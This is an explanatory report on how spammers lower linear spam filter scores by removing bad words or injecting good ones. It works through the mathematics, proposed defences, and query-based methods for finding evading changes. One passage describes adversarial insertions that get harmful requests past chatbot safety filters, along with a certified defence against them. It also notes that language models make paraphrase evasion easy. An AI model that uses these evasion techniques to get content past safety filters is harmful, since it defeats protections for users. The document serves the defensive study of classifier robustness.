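# Removing bad words to evade linear spam filters, and why it is harder to defend against than word injection

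## How a linear spam filter scores words, and how a spammer can lower the score

A linear spam filter assigns a weight to each word in its vocabulary, adds up the weights of the words that occur in a message, and blocks the message if the total reaches a fixed threshold. Words typical of spam (bad words) have positive weights, and words typical of ordinary correspondence (good words) have negative ones. The best-known linear filter is naive Bayes, which researchers first applied to spam in 1998. *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) described it as the most popular spam filter.

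A spammer can lower a message's total score in two ways, by adding more good words or using fewer bad ones. The programmer Paul Graham named both in *So Far, So Good* (2003). Adding good words is word injection, which much of the literature calls the good word attack. Bad word removal is any change after which the filter no longer finds a bad word in the message. Whether removal is harder to defend against depends on how the filter calculates its score.

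### The word vector, the weights and the threshold

The filter starts by reducing each message to a word vector, a list with one entry for every word in the vocabulary: 1 if the word occurs in the message, 0 if it does not. Word order disappears, and so does repetition. Writing x₁, x₂ and so on for the entries and w₁, w₂ and so on for the weights, the score is

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

and the filter compares it with the threshold. A textbook section, *Linear versus nonlinear classifiers*, defines a linear classifier in just these terms, as one that compares a linear combination of features with a threshold. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, an article that first appeared in 2014, use the same sum but move the threshold to the other side as a constant, so that their filter passes anything below zero. They list SpamAssassin,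 Bogofilter and SpamBayes as real filters that include a classifier of this type.

In *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020) collected a vocabulary of more than 20,000 words from 5,000 emails. They could cut it to 500 words without making the filter much less accurate.

Lowering the filter's threshold catches more spam but also blocks more legitimate messages (false positives). *A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002) estimates that most users find a lost legitimate message ten times worse than a spam that gets through. Designers therefore can't lower the threshold very far, so a spammer doesn't have to reduce a message's score as much to get it through.

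### Where the weights come from

Naive Bayes gets its weights by counting. Given a pile of spam and a pile of legitimate mail, it records how often each word turns up in each, then uses Bayes' theorem to turn those frequencies into the odds that a new message is spam. The "naive" part is an assumption that words occur independently of one another within each pile. That's false (a message with "mortgage" in it is more likely to contain "lenders"), but it lets the filter multiply the evidence of the separate words together. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

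log [P(spam | message) / P(legitimate | message)] = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(xᵢ | spam) / P(xᵢ | legitimate)]

The first term on the right reflects how common spam is overall. It is the same for every message, so the filter can absorb it into the threshold. Each remaining term is the evidence from one vocabulary word.

One detail matters for removal. With entries of 0 and 1, an absent word is evidence too. Let p be the share of spam messages that contain a word and q the share of legitimate messages that contain it. If the word is present, it contributes log(p/q); if it is absent, it contributes log((1 − p)/(1 − q)). The filter can add up the "absent" contributions of the whole vocabulary once, absorb that constant into the threshold as well, and give each word a weight equal to the difference:

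w = log(p/q) − log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Suppose "pills" occurs in 11% of spam and 2% of legitimate mail. Using natural logarithms, its presence adds 1.70 to the score and its absence adds −0.10, so its weight is the difference between the two, 1.80. A word found in 5% of spam and 15% of legitimate mail has a weight of about −1.2. A spammer who removes a bad word or adds a good one lowers the score by the size of that word's weight.

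McCallum and Nigam's *A Comparison of Event Models for Naive Bayes Text Classification* compares the first version of naive Bayes with a second, which records how many times each word occurs instead of whether it occurs. The lecture notes *Linear Separators* show that this version is also linear, with each occurrence of a word adding log P(word | spam) − log P(word | legitimate) to the score. Each "pills" a spammer deletes therefore lowers the score a little, and so does each repetition of a good word. In the 0-and-1 version, repeating a good word has no effect, and neither does deleting two out of three mentions of a bad word.

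Logistic regression, which Lowd and Meek call maximum entropy, assumes that the log-odds of spam are a weighted sum of the entries. Instead of computing the weights from counts, it adjusts them all together to make the labels on the training messages as probable as possible. If two bad words always occur together, it splits the weight between them, whereas naive Bayes counts each in full. A linear support vector machine (SVM) treats each training message as a point in a space with one dimension per word. It looks for the flat boundary between spam and legitimate mail that has the largest margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest point.

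All three methods produce weights and a threshold, so the same two attacks apply to all of them, but the weights differ in size. In the filters that Lowd and Meek trained on Hotmail messages, the most extreme weights under logistic regression were more than four times as large as those under naive Bayes, on a common scale. Larger weights let a spammer lower the score more with each word added or removed.

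### An example message

For example, a filter with a threshold of 2.0 blocks any message that scores 2.0 or more. A spam message contains four words from the filter's vocabulary: "cheap", "pills", "order" and "today". The spammer can also add two good words, "meeting" and "thanks".

| Word | Weight | Original spam | "pills" removed | Good words added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cheap | +1.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
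| pills | +1.8 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| order | +0.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| today | +0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| meeting | −1.2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| thanks | −0.7 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Score | | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Result | | blocked | delivered | delivered |

Removing bad words and injecting good words both lower the score. In the sum, the only difference is that removal changes a 1 to a 0 in the word vector, while injection changes a 0 to a 1.

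It matters which word the spammer removes. Without "cheap" the message still scores 2.6. Without "cheap" and "order" it scores exactly 2.0, and the filter still blocks it. To get through by removal alone while keeping "pills", the spammer would have to remove all three of the other words. Removal needs one change here and injection needs two only because of the particular weights in this example.

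Removing a single word can be enough to get a real spam past a filter. Graham's 2002 filter gave each word a spam probability, took the fifteen words furthest from a neutral 0.5, and multiplied their odds, which is equivalent to adding their log-odds. The filter isn't strictly linear, because the choice of fifteen words changes from message to message. One of his sample spams scored 0.9027, just over his cut-off of 0.9, and its bad words included "madam" at 0.99. If "madam" were removed, a sixteenth word would take its place, but that word could be no further from 0.5 than the original fifteen. The new probability therefore could not exceed about 0.30.

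### Omission, substitution and obfuscation

A spammer can leave out a bad word, replace it, or disguise it. Each method removes the word's weight from the filter's sum, but the methods differ in what they leave in the message.

If the spammer omits the word without replacing it, the example becomes "cheap, order today", which scores 1.8, but the reader can no longer tell what is for sale. Spammers can get around this by moving the pitch elsewhere. Graham predicted in 2002 that spam would shrink to a friendly line and a link, and a year later he reported getting such messages regularly. His filter still caught nearly all of them, since a filter can also score the headers and the web address, but they made up most of the 0.3% of spam that it missed.

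With substitution, the spammer replaces a word with another word or phrase that has a similar meaning. If the spammer writes "tablets" for "pills", the other three words still contribute 1.8, so the message gets through only if "tablets" weighs less than 0.2. Finding such a word can be difficult. Graham's example was a mortgage advertisement, which is hard to write without "refinance" (a spam probability of 0.9612 in his filter), "lenders" (0.9862) or "mortgage" (0.9995). He nevertheless thought rewriting was the only form of removal likely to work. He also thought it would put most spammers out of business, because blander wording sells less and because spam software could not do the rewriting ("It would take AI to do that"). The need for AI was a real obstacle in 2003, but it is much less of one now that language models can paraphrase text on request.

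Obfuscation changes the text that the filter processes but keeps the word readable to a person. Zhang and colleagues give the example of "che4p" for "cheap". *Machine Learning for E-mail Spam Filtering*, a review by Bhowmick and Hazarika (2016), lists "f-r-e-e", a version of "free" with an HTML comment hidden inside the word, and a version with a letter encoded as a number. The mail program displays the last two as "free". *Exploring Content Concealment in Email* (2024) describes messages with extra characters, invisible to the reader, scattered through spam-like words.

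Some studies, including one reviewed in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025), treat splitting words as a separate attack called tokenization. The distinction matters little for a linear filter, because either trick sets the original word's entry to 0.

Unlike omission, obfuscation leaves a new token behind, and this can backfire. The first time "p1lls" appears, it has no weight and the example scores 1.8. Graham's filter even treated unknown words as slightly more likely to be legitimate, with a default spam probability of 0.4. Once users have reported a few such messages, the filter learns that "p1lls" appears only in spam. In Graham's filter, "Viagra" had a spam probability of 0.9848 and "V1agra" had 0.9998. In log-odds that is 4.2 against 8.5, so the misspelling weighed twice as much as the correct spelling. He cautioned that the gap would be smaller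 for most people, because much of his legitimate mail was about spam and mentioned Viagra. His figures also come from one man's mailbox in 2003, and they don't cover misspellings that no filter has seen before.

### Evasion and poisoning

The attacks described so far are evasion attacks, in which the spammer changes the message but not the filter. In a poisoning attack, the spammer tampers with the training data so that the filter learns the wrong weights. Biggio and colleagues call these exploratory and causative attacks, respectively.

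A well-known poisoning attack targeted SpamBayes, an open-source filter. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) describes how training on the attacker's messages makes the filter give a higher spam score to every word in the dictionary. Legitimate mail is full of dictionary words, so the filter's owner starts losing real messages.

The terms in the older literature can be misleading. Bhowmick and Hazarika classify adding innocent words to spam as "Bayesian poisoning", although by itself it is only evasion. They have a reason to, because when a user marks a padded message as spam and the filter retrains, the filter begins to count the padding as evidence of spam. In the example, the score for "meeting" would rise from −1.2 towards zero, and the filter might end up blocking some legitimate messages about meetings. An injection attack can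 therefore become a mild poisoning attack, whether or not the spammer intended it.

### What the spammer knows

The success of either attack depends on how well the spammer can pick the words. Biggio and colleagues list what an attacker might know: the training data, the vocabulary, the learning method, the weights and threshold, and any feedback the filter gives. Studies usually also set a budget, the maximum number of words the attacker may change in one message.

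An attacker who knows the filter's weights can see that "pills" adds 1.8 to the spam score and remove it from the message. Attackers rarely have this knowledge, but assuming they do is useful to a designer, because a filter that withstands such an attacker will also withstand those who know less.

An attacker who knows only the filter's verdicts has to experiment. Lowd and Meek call this an active attack and note that it requires user-level access to the filter, such as an account behind it. Deleting one word at a time from the example spam produces scores of 2.6, 1.8, 3.0 and 3.4, so the attacker needs only four test messages to find that "pills" is the word to drop.

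A spammer who has only public text can still make educated guesses about how a filter scores words, which Lowd and Meek call a passive attack. Spam is easy to collect, but other people's legitimate mail is not, so they used news articles and similar text instead and looked for words that were common there and rare in spam. They note that this is close to the ratio that naive Bayes computes. The reverse comparison finds bad words. A more thorough spammer can follow the procedure in Zhang and colleagues, which is to train a surrogate filter on similar mail, work out the attack against the surrogate, and send the result to the real filter.

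A spammer who doesn't know how the filter scores words will probably find it harder to choose words to inject than words to remove. The candidates for removal are already in the message, four of them here, while any word in the dictionary is a candidate for injection. Good words can also be specific to the recipient. Graham found that "Lisp", a programming language he used, worked almost like a password to his inbox, and a stranger would have had to guess it. A spammer selling pills can easily tell that "pills" is a bad word, but will find it harder to write the message without it.

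Some defences stop injected words from lowering the score. In a non-negative filter, for example, no word can have a weight below zero, and *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) presents this as eliminating the good word attack. If "meeting" and "thanks" have zero weight in the example and the other weights stay the same, the padded spam scores 3.6 and stays blocked, but the spam without "pills" still scores 1.8 and gets through.

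## What the mathematics says about removing and adding words

A linear filter's score is a sum, so it's possible to calculate exactly how far a spammer can lower it by adding words, removing words, or both. The results hold for any weights, however the filter learned them. A filter can protect completely against word injection by giving up some accuracy, but protecting completely against bad word removal would require blocking a lot of ordinary mail.

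### The best attack under a budget

Biggio and colleagues worked out the best attack for a spammer who knows the filter's weights and may change at most n entries of the word vector. Each change moves the score by that word's weight, whatever else is in the message, so the spammer can rank the vocabulary by absolute weight. The spammer then works down the list, removing bad words that are present and adding good words that are missing, and stops after n changes.

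No other set of n changes lowers the score further, because replacing any of these changes with one lower on the list never produces a larger drop. In the example message, the order is "pills" (1.8), "meeting" (1.2), "cheap" (1.0), "thanks" (0.7), "order" (0.6) and "today" (0.2). The table gives the lowest score the spammer can reach with each budget. The filter delivers any message that scores below 2.0.

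| Budget | Removal only | Injection only | Both attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 1.7 | −0.4 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 1.7 | −1.1 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 1.7 | −1.7 |
| 6 | 0.0 | 1.7 | −1.9 |

Biggio and colleagues trained eight filters on 10,000 emails from a public 2007 collection and ran the combined attack against them. The filters used logistic regression or a linear SVM, with vocabularies of 1,000 to 20,000 words. All the test spam got through once the attacker could add or remove a total of 30 to 50 words, depending on the filter. Because additions and removals counted toward the same limit, the result doesn't show which contributed more. They also edited the word vectors directly, without checking whether anyone could write the resulting messages.

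The budget counts changes to vocabulary words, so replacing "pills" with "tablets" takes two changes if "tablets" is in the vocabulary and one if it isn't.

### How much room each attack has

The score formula limits how far each attack can lower a message's score (original derivation). Removing bad words can lower it by at most the total positive weight of the bad words in the message. Injecting good words can lower it by at most the total absolute weight of the good words not yet in the message. The limit on removal therefore depends on what the spammer wrote, while the limit on injection depends mostly on the filter's vocabulary.

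With a vocabulary of realistic size, injection can usually lower a message's score much more than removal can. Suppose a filter has 8,000 good words with an average weight of −0.1, and a spam message contains 40 bad words with an average weight of 0.5. Removal can lower the score by at most 20 points, but injection can lower it by 800 if the message contains no good words already. The gap is wider in the version of naive Bayes that counts repetitions, because a spammer can delete each bad word only as often as it occurs but can add a good word any number of times. In the earlier example, three copies of "thanks" would lower the score from 3.6 to 1.5.

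Once a message scores low enough to be delivered, lowering its score further doesn't help the spammer, since the filter delivers a message at 1.9 just as it does at −500. Removing bad words usually can't lower a score as far as adding good words can, but if the threshold is above zero, it can always lower it far enough, because a message with no bad words scores zero or less. Adding good words doesn't guarantee delivery. With a threshold of 1.5 in the example, adding both good words would leave the spam blocked at 1.7, while removing "pills" and "cheap" would get it through at 0.8. If the filter has thousands of good words, though, a spammer is unlikely to run out of them.

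The number of changes needed to evade an unprotected filter depends on the largest weights available to each attack. A spammer who injects words can pick the most strongly legitimate words in the vocabulary, while one who removes words is limited to the bad words in the message. If the filter's good and bad words had weights of the same sizes, and the spam contained no good words, injection would do at least as well as removal with any given number of changes. Unequal weights can let removal do better, as they do in the example.

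### Why injection fails against a non-negative filter

Suppose a spammer adds words to a message that a non-negative filter has blocked. The new score is the old score plus the weights of the added words. None of those weights is negative, so the score can't fall, and the filter still blocks the message no matter how many words the spammer adds or how much the spammer knows about the weights.

Removing "pills" still gets the example spam past a non-negative filter, and every useful filter of this kind has the same weakness. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* points out that such a filter classifies an empty message, which scores zero, as legitimate. No message can score less than zero, so a filter that blocked a score of zero would block every message. A spammer who can delete any number of words can therefore always get through.

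Malware researchers use the same idea, since their detectors often record which features a program contains, the way a spam filter records words. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, describe how harmless features cancel out the evidence of malicious ones when a linear detector adds them up. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, prove a more general result about robust detectors, which they define as those where the attacker's permitted changes can never turn a "malicious" verdict into a "benign" one. A detector is robust if those changes can only increase its features and its score never falls when a feature increases.

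They also prove a converse, that any robust detector can be rewritten, after some processing of its features, as one whose score never falls. The processing is needed because a filter can resist injection even with a negative weight. Suppose a filter has one bad word at +3, one good word at −0.5 and a threshold of 2 (an original example). Adding the good word lowers the spam's score from 3 to 2.5, which is still above the threshold, so the spam is still blocked. Non-negative weights are therefore enough to stop injection, but they aren't necessary.

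Their drawback is that legitimate words no longer count in a message's favour. If a legitimate message contains every word of a spam message and others, it must score at least as high as the spam, so the filter can't block the spam without also blocking the legitimate message. Herzog and colleagues report the equivalent problem for 32% of the malware in their Android data when detectors used 10,000 features, and for 3% when detectors used every feature.

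The same researchers retrained a linear Android detector with non-negative weights. This cut the success rate of an attack that added harmless code with full knowledge of the detector from 100% to 0%. The detector's F1 score, which combines the share of malware it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, fell from 30.5% to 23.6%. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) cites an earlier malware classifier whose detection rate dropped by 13% under the same kind of constraint. These figures are for malware detectors, so a spam filter could lose more or less accuracy.

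### A filter with no positive weights

The reverse design gives every word a weight of zero or less. Removing a word then raises the score or leaves it unchanged, so removing words can never get a blocked message delivered. The proof is the same as for the non-negative filter, with the signs reversed.

A filter with only negative weights can't score any message above zero, so its threshold must be zero or lower to block anything. Suppose the example filter keeps only its negative weights and uses a threshold of −1.0. The original spam scores 0 with or without "pills", so the filter blocks it either way. If the spammer adds "meeting", the score falls to −1.2 and the message gets through.

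The filter causes a bigger problem for legitimate senders. It blocks a note that contains "thanks" but not "meeting", which scores −0.7, as well as any short reply that contains neither word and an empty message with a photograph attached. A message gets through only if it contains enough words from a list, which act like passwords. This might work for one person with unusual interests, such as Graham, who observed that "Lisp" almost guaranteed entry to his inbox, but a stranger writing to him for the first time might not use any of the words on his list.

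A score that falls as "good" features increase makes sense in some settings. *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (2021) proposes one that falls as an account's number of followers rises, because an attacker has to spend money to acquire followers, whereas adding "meeting" to an email costs almost nothing.

### Why no filter can resist unlimited use of both attacks

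No useful filter can combine the strengths of both designs if the spammer can add and remove as many words as they like. The proof is original, but it uses the definition of robustness from Gimenez and colleagues, under which a filter that blocks a message must also block everything the attacker can turn it into.

Suppose the filter blocks at least one message, A, and let B be any other message. If the spammer deletes every word of A, the filter must still block the empty message that remains. If the spammer then adds all the words of B, the filter must also block the result, which has the same word vector as B. Since B can be any message, the filter must block either all mail or none.

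The proof doesn't depend on weights, so it also covers neural networks and any other filter that uses only the word vector. It doesn't apply to other evidence a filter might use, such as the sender's address or a link's destination, unless the spammer can freely change that evidence too.

Two earlier works limited their attackers for a similar reason. In *Nightmare at Test Time*, Globerson and Roweis (2006) studied classifiers that lose some of their features after training. They limited the number of deletions because a classifier with every feature deleted has no access to the true data. In *Gaussian Robust Classification*, Ginodi (2010) extended the point to other kinds of interference, noting that an unrestricted adversary can leave the data with no information.

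The spammer in the proof is unrealistic, because a spammer who replaces an advertisement for pills with unrelated text evades the filter but no longer advertises the pills. A practical defence can therefore assume a limit on the number or kind of changes.

Gimenez and colleagues give an example of the second kind from malware. An attacker can replace the Windows function CreateFile with an equivalent, CreateFileEx, which lowers one feature's count and raises another's. A detector that counts the two together isn't affected by the swap. A spam filter could do the same by giving "pills" and "tablets" a single shared entry in the word vector. As long as spammers only swap words within known groups, the filter can ignore the swaps and still tell spam from other mail. The protection no longer applies once a spammer finds a replacement outside the group.

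### What evidence each attack leaves behind

Word injection leaves all of the original spam in the message. In terms of word vectors, the original is a subset of the new message, so a filter can look for it by checking parts of the message separately.

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) turned this into a guarantee for chatbots in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*. Attackers add text to a harmful request to get it past a chatbot's safety filter. The procedure in the paper deletes every combination of up to d tokens (words or pieces of words) from the request and runs the filter on each resulting version. If the filter flags any version, the procedure rejects the request. When the attacker has inserted at most d tokens, one of the versions must be the original request, so the procedure catches every altered request whose original the filter would have caught.

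The number of versions grows roughly as nᵈ for a request of n tokens and up to d deletions. With the faster of the two safety filters that Kumar and colleagues tested, the average time per request rose from 0.32 seconds for up to two deletions to 28 seconds for up to six. The guarantee covers only insertions, because if the attacker has deleted or replaced part of the original, any or all of the versions may not match it.

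*A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks* (Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge, 2008) had already described a simpler form of the idea, in which a filter splits each email into parts and classifies the email as spam if any part is spam. One method cuts the email in half, since spammers usually put the good words at the beginning or the end. Another sorts the words into those typical of spam, those typical of legitimate mail, and neutral ones. These methods only approximately separate the original spam from the added words, so they don't offer the guarantee that checking every subset would.

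For a linear filter, the highest-scoring subset is always the one that leaves out every good word, so there is no need to check the subsets one by one (original derivation). Checking them all gives the same result as setting the negative weights to zero, which makes the filter non-negative. In the padded example, the highest-scoring subset is the original spam, with a score of 3.6.

A filter that checks subsets of a message's words can also block legitimate mail. Suppose a pharmacist's message contains "pills", "today" and "meeting". It scores 0.8 in the ordinary filter and gets through. Without "meeting" it scores 2.0, so the filter that checks subsets blocks it.

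After a spammer removes bad words, the original spam consists of every word in the message plus the removed words. To find the original, a filter would have to consider which words might be missing. If a message contains 100 words from a vocabulary of 20,000, a spammer might have added any of 4,950 pairs of words, but might have removed any of about 198 million pairs.

A linear filter can skip this search as well, because the highest-scoring superset is always the message with every missing bad word added. But nearly every message is missing nearly all of the bad words, so the check raises the scores of spam and legitimate mail by similar amounts. In the example, a legitimate note that contains only "thanks" would score 2.9 with all four bad words added, and the filter would block it. Only messages with both "meeting" and "thanks" could get through. With the superset check, the filter is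 equivalent to one with no positive weights and a threshold of −1.6.

Assuming the spammer removed only one word doesn't help much. A legitimate message whose only vocabulary word is "today" scores 0.2. If the filter has to allow for a missing "pills", the score becomes 2.0 and the filter blocks the message. With thousands of bad words in the vocabulary, some of them probably with larger weights than "pills", the filter would block a lot of ordinary mail this way.

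The attacks differ in how well the remaining evidence separates spam from legitimate mail. Checking subsets relies on suspicious words that are in the message. Most people's mail contains few of these words, though a pharmacist may sometimes use them. Checking supersets relies on words missing from the message, which are also missing from almost everybody's mail.

### A guarantee against a limited number of removals

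A filter doesn't have to guess which words are missing if it starts with a large enough margin above the threshold. The method comes from Globerson and Roweis, who showed that the most damaging deletion of K features takes away the K that contribute most to the correct verdict. For spam, these are the K bad words in the message with the largest weights. The message stays blocked after any K removals if

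score − (sum of the K largest positive weights in the message) ≥ threshold

If the message has fewer than K bad words, the sum includes all of them. The condition is exact because, when it fails, removing those words gets the message through.

Removing one word is enough to get the example spam past the filter, because taking out the word that weighs 1.8 lowers the score from 3.6 to 1.8, which is below the threshold. Now suppose the filter spreads the same total weight evenly, so that "cheap", "pills", "order" and "today" each weigh 0.9. Removing one word leaves 2.7, which is still above the threshold, and removing a second leaves 1.8, so the spammer has to remove two words instead of one.

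For a given message and score, removing bad words is hardest when the score is spread evenly across them (original derivation). If the weights of m bad words add up to a score of s, the K largest add up to at least K × s/m, and to exactly that when all the weights are equal. With equal weights and a threshold t, the spammer has to remove more than m × (1 − t/s) words. In the example, this is more than 1.78, so the spammer has to remove two. If the same 3.6 came from twenty bad words instead of four, the spammer would have to remove nine.

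However, a filter uses one set of weights for all its mail, so a change that protects one message can cause a mistake on another. A shorter spam containing "pills" and "order" scores 2.4 with the original weights and is blocked, but it scores 1.8 with equal weights and gets through. The same change raises the score of a legitimate message containing "cheap", "order" and "today" from 1.8 to 2.7, so the filter blocks it. Globerson and Roweis handle this trade-off by choosing weights that keep the total error low across the training messages when each one loses its K most useful features.

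The guarantee can also cover injection if the filter is non-negative (original derivation). Removing K words leaves the score at or above the threshold, and adding any number of words can't lower it. A non-negative filter with four equal weights of 0.9 would block the example spam after any one removal and any number of additions. This doesn't contradict the impossibility proof, because the spammer can no longer empty the message.

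*On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* treats a PDF file as a tree with 42 main branches. One of its guarantees covers deletions within any two branches, while another covers insertions within as many as 41. According to the paper, a guarantee covering changes to more branches can make malicious files look more like harmless ones to the classifier, which can affect its false positive rate.

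### Where the costs come in

The two attacks are mathematically symmetric (original derivation). If the filter recorded a 1 for each absent word and a 0 for each present word, every weight would change sign and the threshold would shift by a constant, but the filter would classify every message the same way. Removing a word would then change a 0 to a 1, as adding a word does in the usual notation. Any theorem about injection therefore has a counterpart about removal, and the scoring formula alone can't make one attack harder to defend against than the other.

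The ranking of changes, the two one-sided defences, the impossibility proof and the test for K removals are mathematical results that hold for any mail. The claim that removal is harder to defend against also depends on facts about mail and the people who send and receive it. For example, a message contains only a small part of the vocabulary. If ordinary messages contained most of the filter's bad words, a message without them would be suspicious, and a superset check might be useful.

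The choice between the two one-sided filters also depends on how much a false positive harms the recipient. A non-negative filter loses accuracy, while a filter with no positive weights would block short or unusual legitimate messages. Graham estimates that losing a legitimate message is ten times worse than receiving a spam. By that estimate, the filter with no positive weights would have to stop a very large amount of extra spam to be worthwhile.

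A budget that counts every change equally ignores that some changes are harder for the attacker to make, or do more harm to the attacker's aims, than others. Gimenez and colleagues note that standard tools can add sections to a malicious program automatically, whereas removing some of its imported functions requires the source code. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* similarly argues that a malware author can't easily delete content because the program still has to work. For malware, then, stopping additions may be most of what a defender needs. Spam, by contrast, only has to persuade somebody, and the word vector doesn't show how much removing a word reduces sales.

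Suppose adding a word carries a penalty of 1 for the spammer, and leaving out "pills" carries a penalty of 5 because fewer readers understand the offer. In the example, injection gets the message through with a total penalty of 2 and removal with 5, even though removal needs fewer changes. If the spammer can instead disguise "pills" so that people still read it correctly, the penalty for removal might drop to 1, which is lower than the penalty for injection.

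## Simulated attacks on word vectors

Researchers can attack a linear filter without writing any spam. They train the filter on real email, change some entries in the word vectors of the spam messages, and count how many messages the filter still blocks. A program can alter thousands of vectors this way. However, the main experiments on linear filters don't measure bad word removal by itself. One tested only injection, and the others let the attacker both add and remove words under a shared limit on changes.

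### Injecting words into Hotmail spam

Lowd and Meek tested only injection. Their messages came from Hotmail users who had volunteered to label some of their mail as spam or legitimate. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 messages from before May 2004, then tested both on 10,000 messages that other users received in the first eight days of that month. The filters used just under 290,000 features, including words from the subject and body and many features of the message headers.

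Lowd and Meek set the thresholds so that each filter blocked 10% of the legitimate test messages. That rate would be high for a working filter, but they attributed some of it to volunteers mislabelling their mail. When they briefly tried 5%, the filters were easier to evade. Evading a filter with a more realistic threshold might therefore take fewer added words than they reported.

To compare the two filters, they rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam scored 1 above the threshold. On this scale, a word with a weight of −0.01 moves that message 1% of the way to the threshold. A list of good words with a total weight of −1 gets half the blocked spam through.

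The first attacks used no feedback from the filter. Adding random dictionary words made spam look more like spam, because the average dictionary word had a positive weight. Lowd and Meek attribute this to the many spammers who were already padding their messages with random words. Adding common English words worked, but a spammer would have needed roughly 850 to 2,100 of them.

The best lists contained words that were much more common in ordinary text than in spam. To get half of the blocked spam past naive Bayes, a spammer needed 112 words from a list based on Reuters news articles. Against maximum entropy, a spammer needed 149 words from a list based on Usenet discussions, but 735 from the Reuters list. A spammer without feedback wouldn't know which list to use. Lowd and Meek extrapolated these numbers from the weights of the words on each list.

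A spammer who can send test messages does much better. The spammer starts with a legitimate message and changes it into a spam message one word at a time, stopping as soon as the filter blocks it. The filter only just blocks this message. The spammer then adds each dictionary word to it in turn, and any word that gets it delivered must be a good word.

A slower version of the search also ranks the good words. The spammer first finds some bad words by adding dictionary words to a message that the filter barely delivers. The spammer then adds both a bad word and a good word to the message that the filter barely blocks. If the filter delivers the result, the good word outweighs the bad one.

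| Attack | Words added, naive Bayes | Test messages | Words added, maximum entropy | Test messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test messages | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| First good words found | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Best good words found | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

Whether 60,000 test messages are worth sending depends on the target. Lowd and Meek considered 100,000 reasonable for getting 10 million emails past a filter, but thought even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts.

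They also tried the attack on individual messages, adding words from a list of 1,000 until the spam got through or had 100 extra words. With the best lists, naive Bayes blocked 87% less spam and maximum entropy blocked 99.9% less, although both filters recovered after retraining on altered messages.

The slower search gives the spammer a list of bad words as a by-product. Lowd and Meek used that list only to rank the good words and left attacks that obfuscate words for future work.

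### What removing a word would be worth

Their scale also works for removal. The table shows, for each weight they published, how many words of that weight would have to be removed to lower a score by 1. These counts were calculated for this report.

| Weight | Naive Bayes | Words needed | Maximum entropy | Words needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest bad word | 0.1302 | 8 | 0.5398 | 2 |
| Strongest good word | −0.1329 | 8 | −0.6346 | 2 |
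| Average bad word | 0.0449 | 23 | 0.0199 | 51 |
| Average good word | −0.0243 | 42 | −0.0229 | 44 |

Removing the strongest bad word would take the median blocked spam 13% of the way to the threshold in the naive Bayes filter and 54% of the way in the maximum entropy filter. The strongest good word weighs slightly more than the strongest bad word in both filters, so the strongest words give neither attack much of an advantage. The average bad word weighs 85% more than the average good word in naive Bayes, but 13% less in maximum entropy.

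These numbers are only a rough guide to what a spammer could achieve. The strongest weights may belong to header features, which a spammer can't change by removing words from the text. The averages cover the whole vocabulary, much of which rarely occurs in messages. Even injection was harder than the strongest weights suggest. Eight words with the strongest weight would be enough against naive Bayes, but the best attack needed 29.

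Lowd and Meek also give no figure for removal that corresponds to "29 words for half of the blocked spam". Adding a list of good words lowers the score by the same amount for every message that doesn't already contain them, so a spammer can use one list for a whole campaign. But the effect of removal depends on which bad words each message contains, so to measure it, they would have had to go through their blocked spam message by message.

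### Finding a small set of changes from verdicts alone

In a companion paper, *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) considered a spammer who can add and remove words but sees only whether the filter blocks each test message. They call the spammer's task adversarial classifier reverse engineering (ACRE). The spammer has an ideal version of the spam, which the filter blocks, and some other message that the filter lets through. The aim is to find a message that gets through with the fewest changes to the ideal spam, where each word added or removed counts as one change.

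The algorithm starts from the delivered message and lists every way in which its word vector differs from that of the ideal spam. It then repeats two steps until neither helps:

1. Undo each change in turn, and leave it undone if the filter still delivers the message.
2. Try to replace each pair of remaining changes with a single new one.

Suppose the ideal spam is the earlier example, "cheap", "pills", "order" and "today", and the delivered message contains only "meeting" and "thanks". The two messages differ by six words. Restoring the four spam words one by one gives scores of −0.9, 0.9, 1.5 and 1.7, all below the threshold of 2.0, so the spammer keeps them. Removing "meeting" would then raise the score to 2.9, and removing "thanks" would raise it to 2.4. Both scores are above the threshold, so both words stay. The spammer now has an injection attack with two added words.

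In the second step, the spammer takes out both good words and looks for one change to replace them. Removing "cheap" gives a score of 2.6, which is too high, but removing "pills" lowers it to 1.8. After eight test messages, the spammer has found the attack with the fewest changes, which is to remove only "pills".

The spammer never learns the weights. Learning everything about the filter this way would be impractical. Lowd and Meek prove that determining whether a given word can ever change the verdict is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large vocabulary.

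The algorithm is still guaranteed to find a set of changes at most twice as large as the smallest possible one, and the number of test messages it needs grows only polynomially with the size of the vocabulary. Lowd and Meek sketch the proof on a poster for the paper, using the two steps above. If a set less than half the size also worked, its changes would have to be more than twice as effective on average. At least one of them would then outweigh the two weakest changes in the spammer's current set. The second step would have found that replacement, so the algorithm would not have stopped.

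For filters that record only whether a word is present, Lowd and Meek prove the guarantee only when every change has the same cost. They point out that removing the product's name would probably have a higher cost for a spammer than removing most other words. In the example, the algorithm deletes the product's name instead of making two harmless additions.

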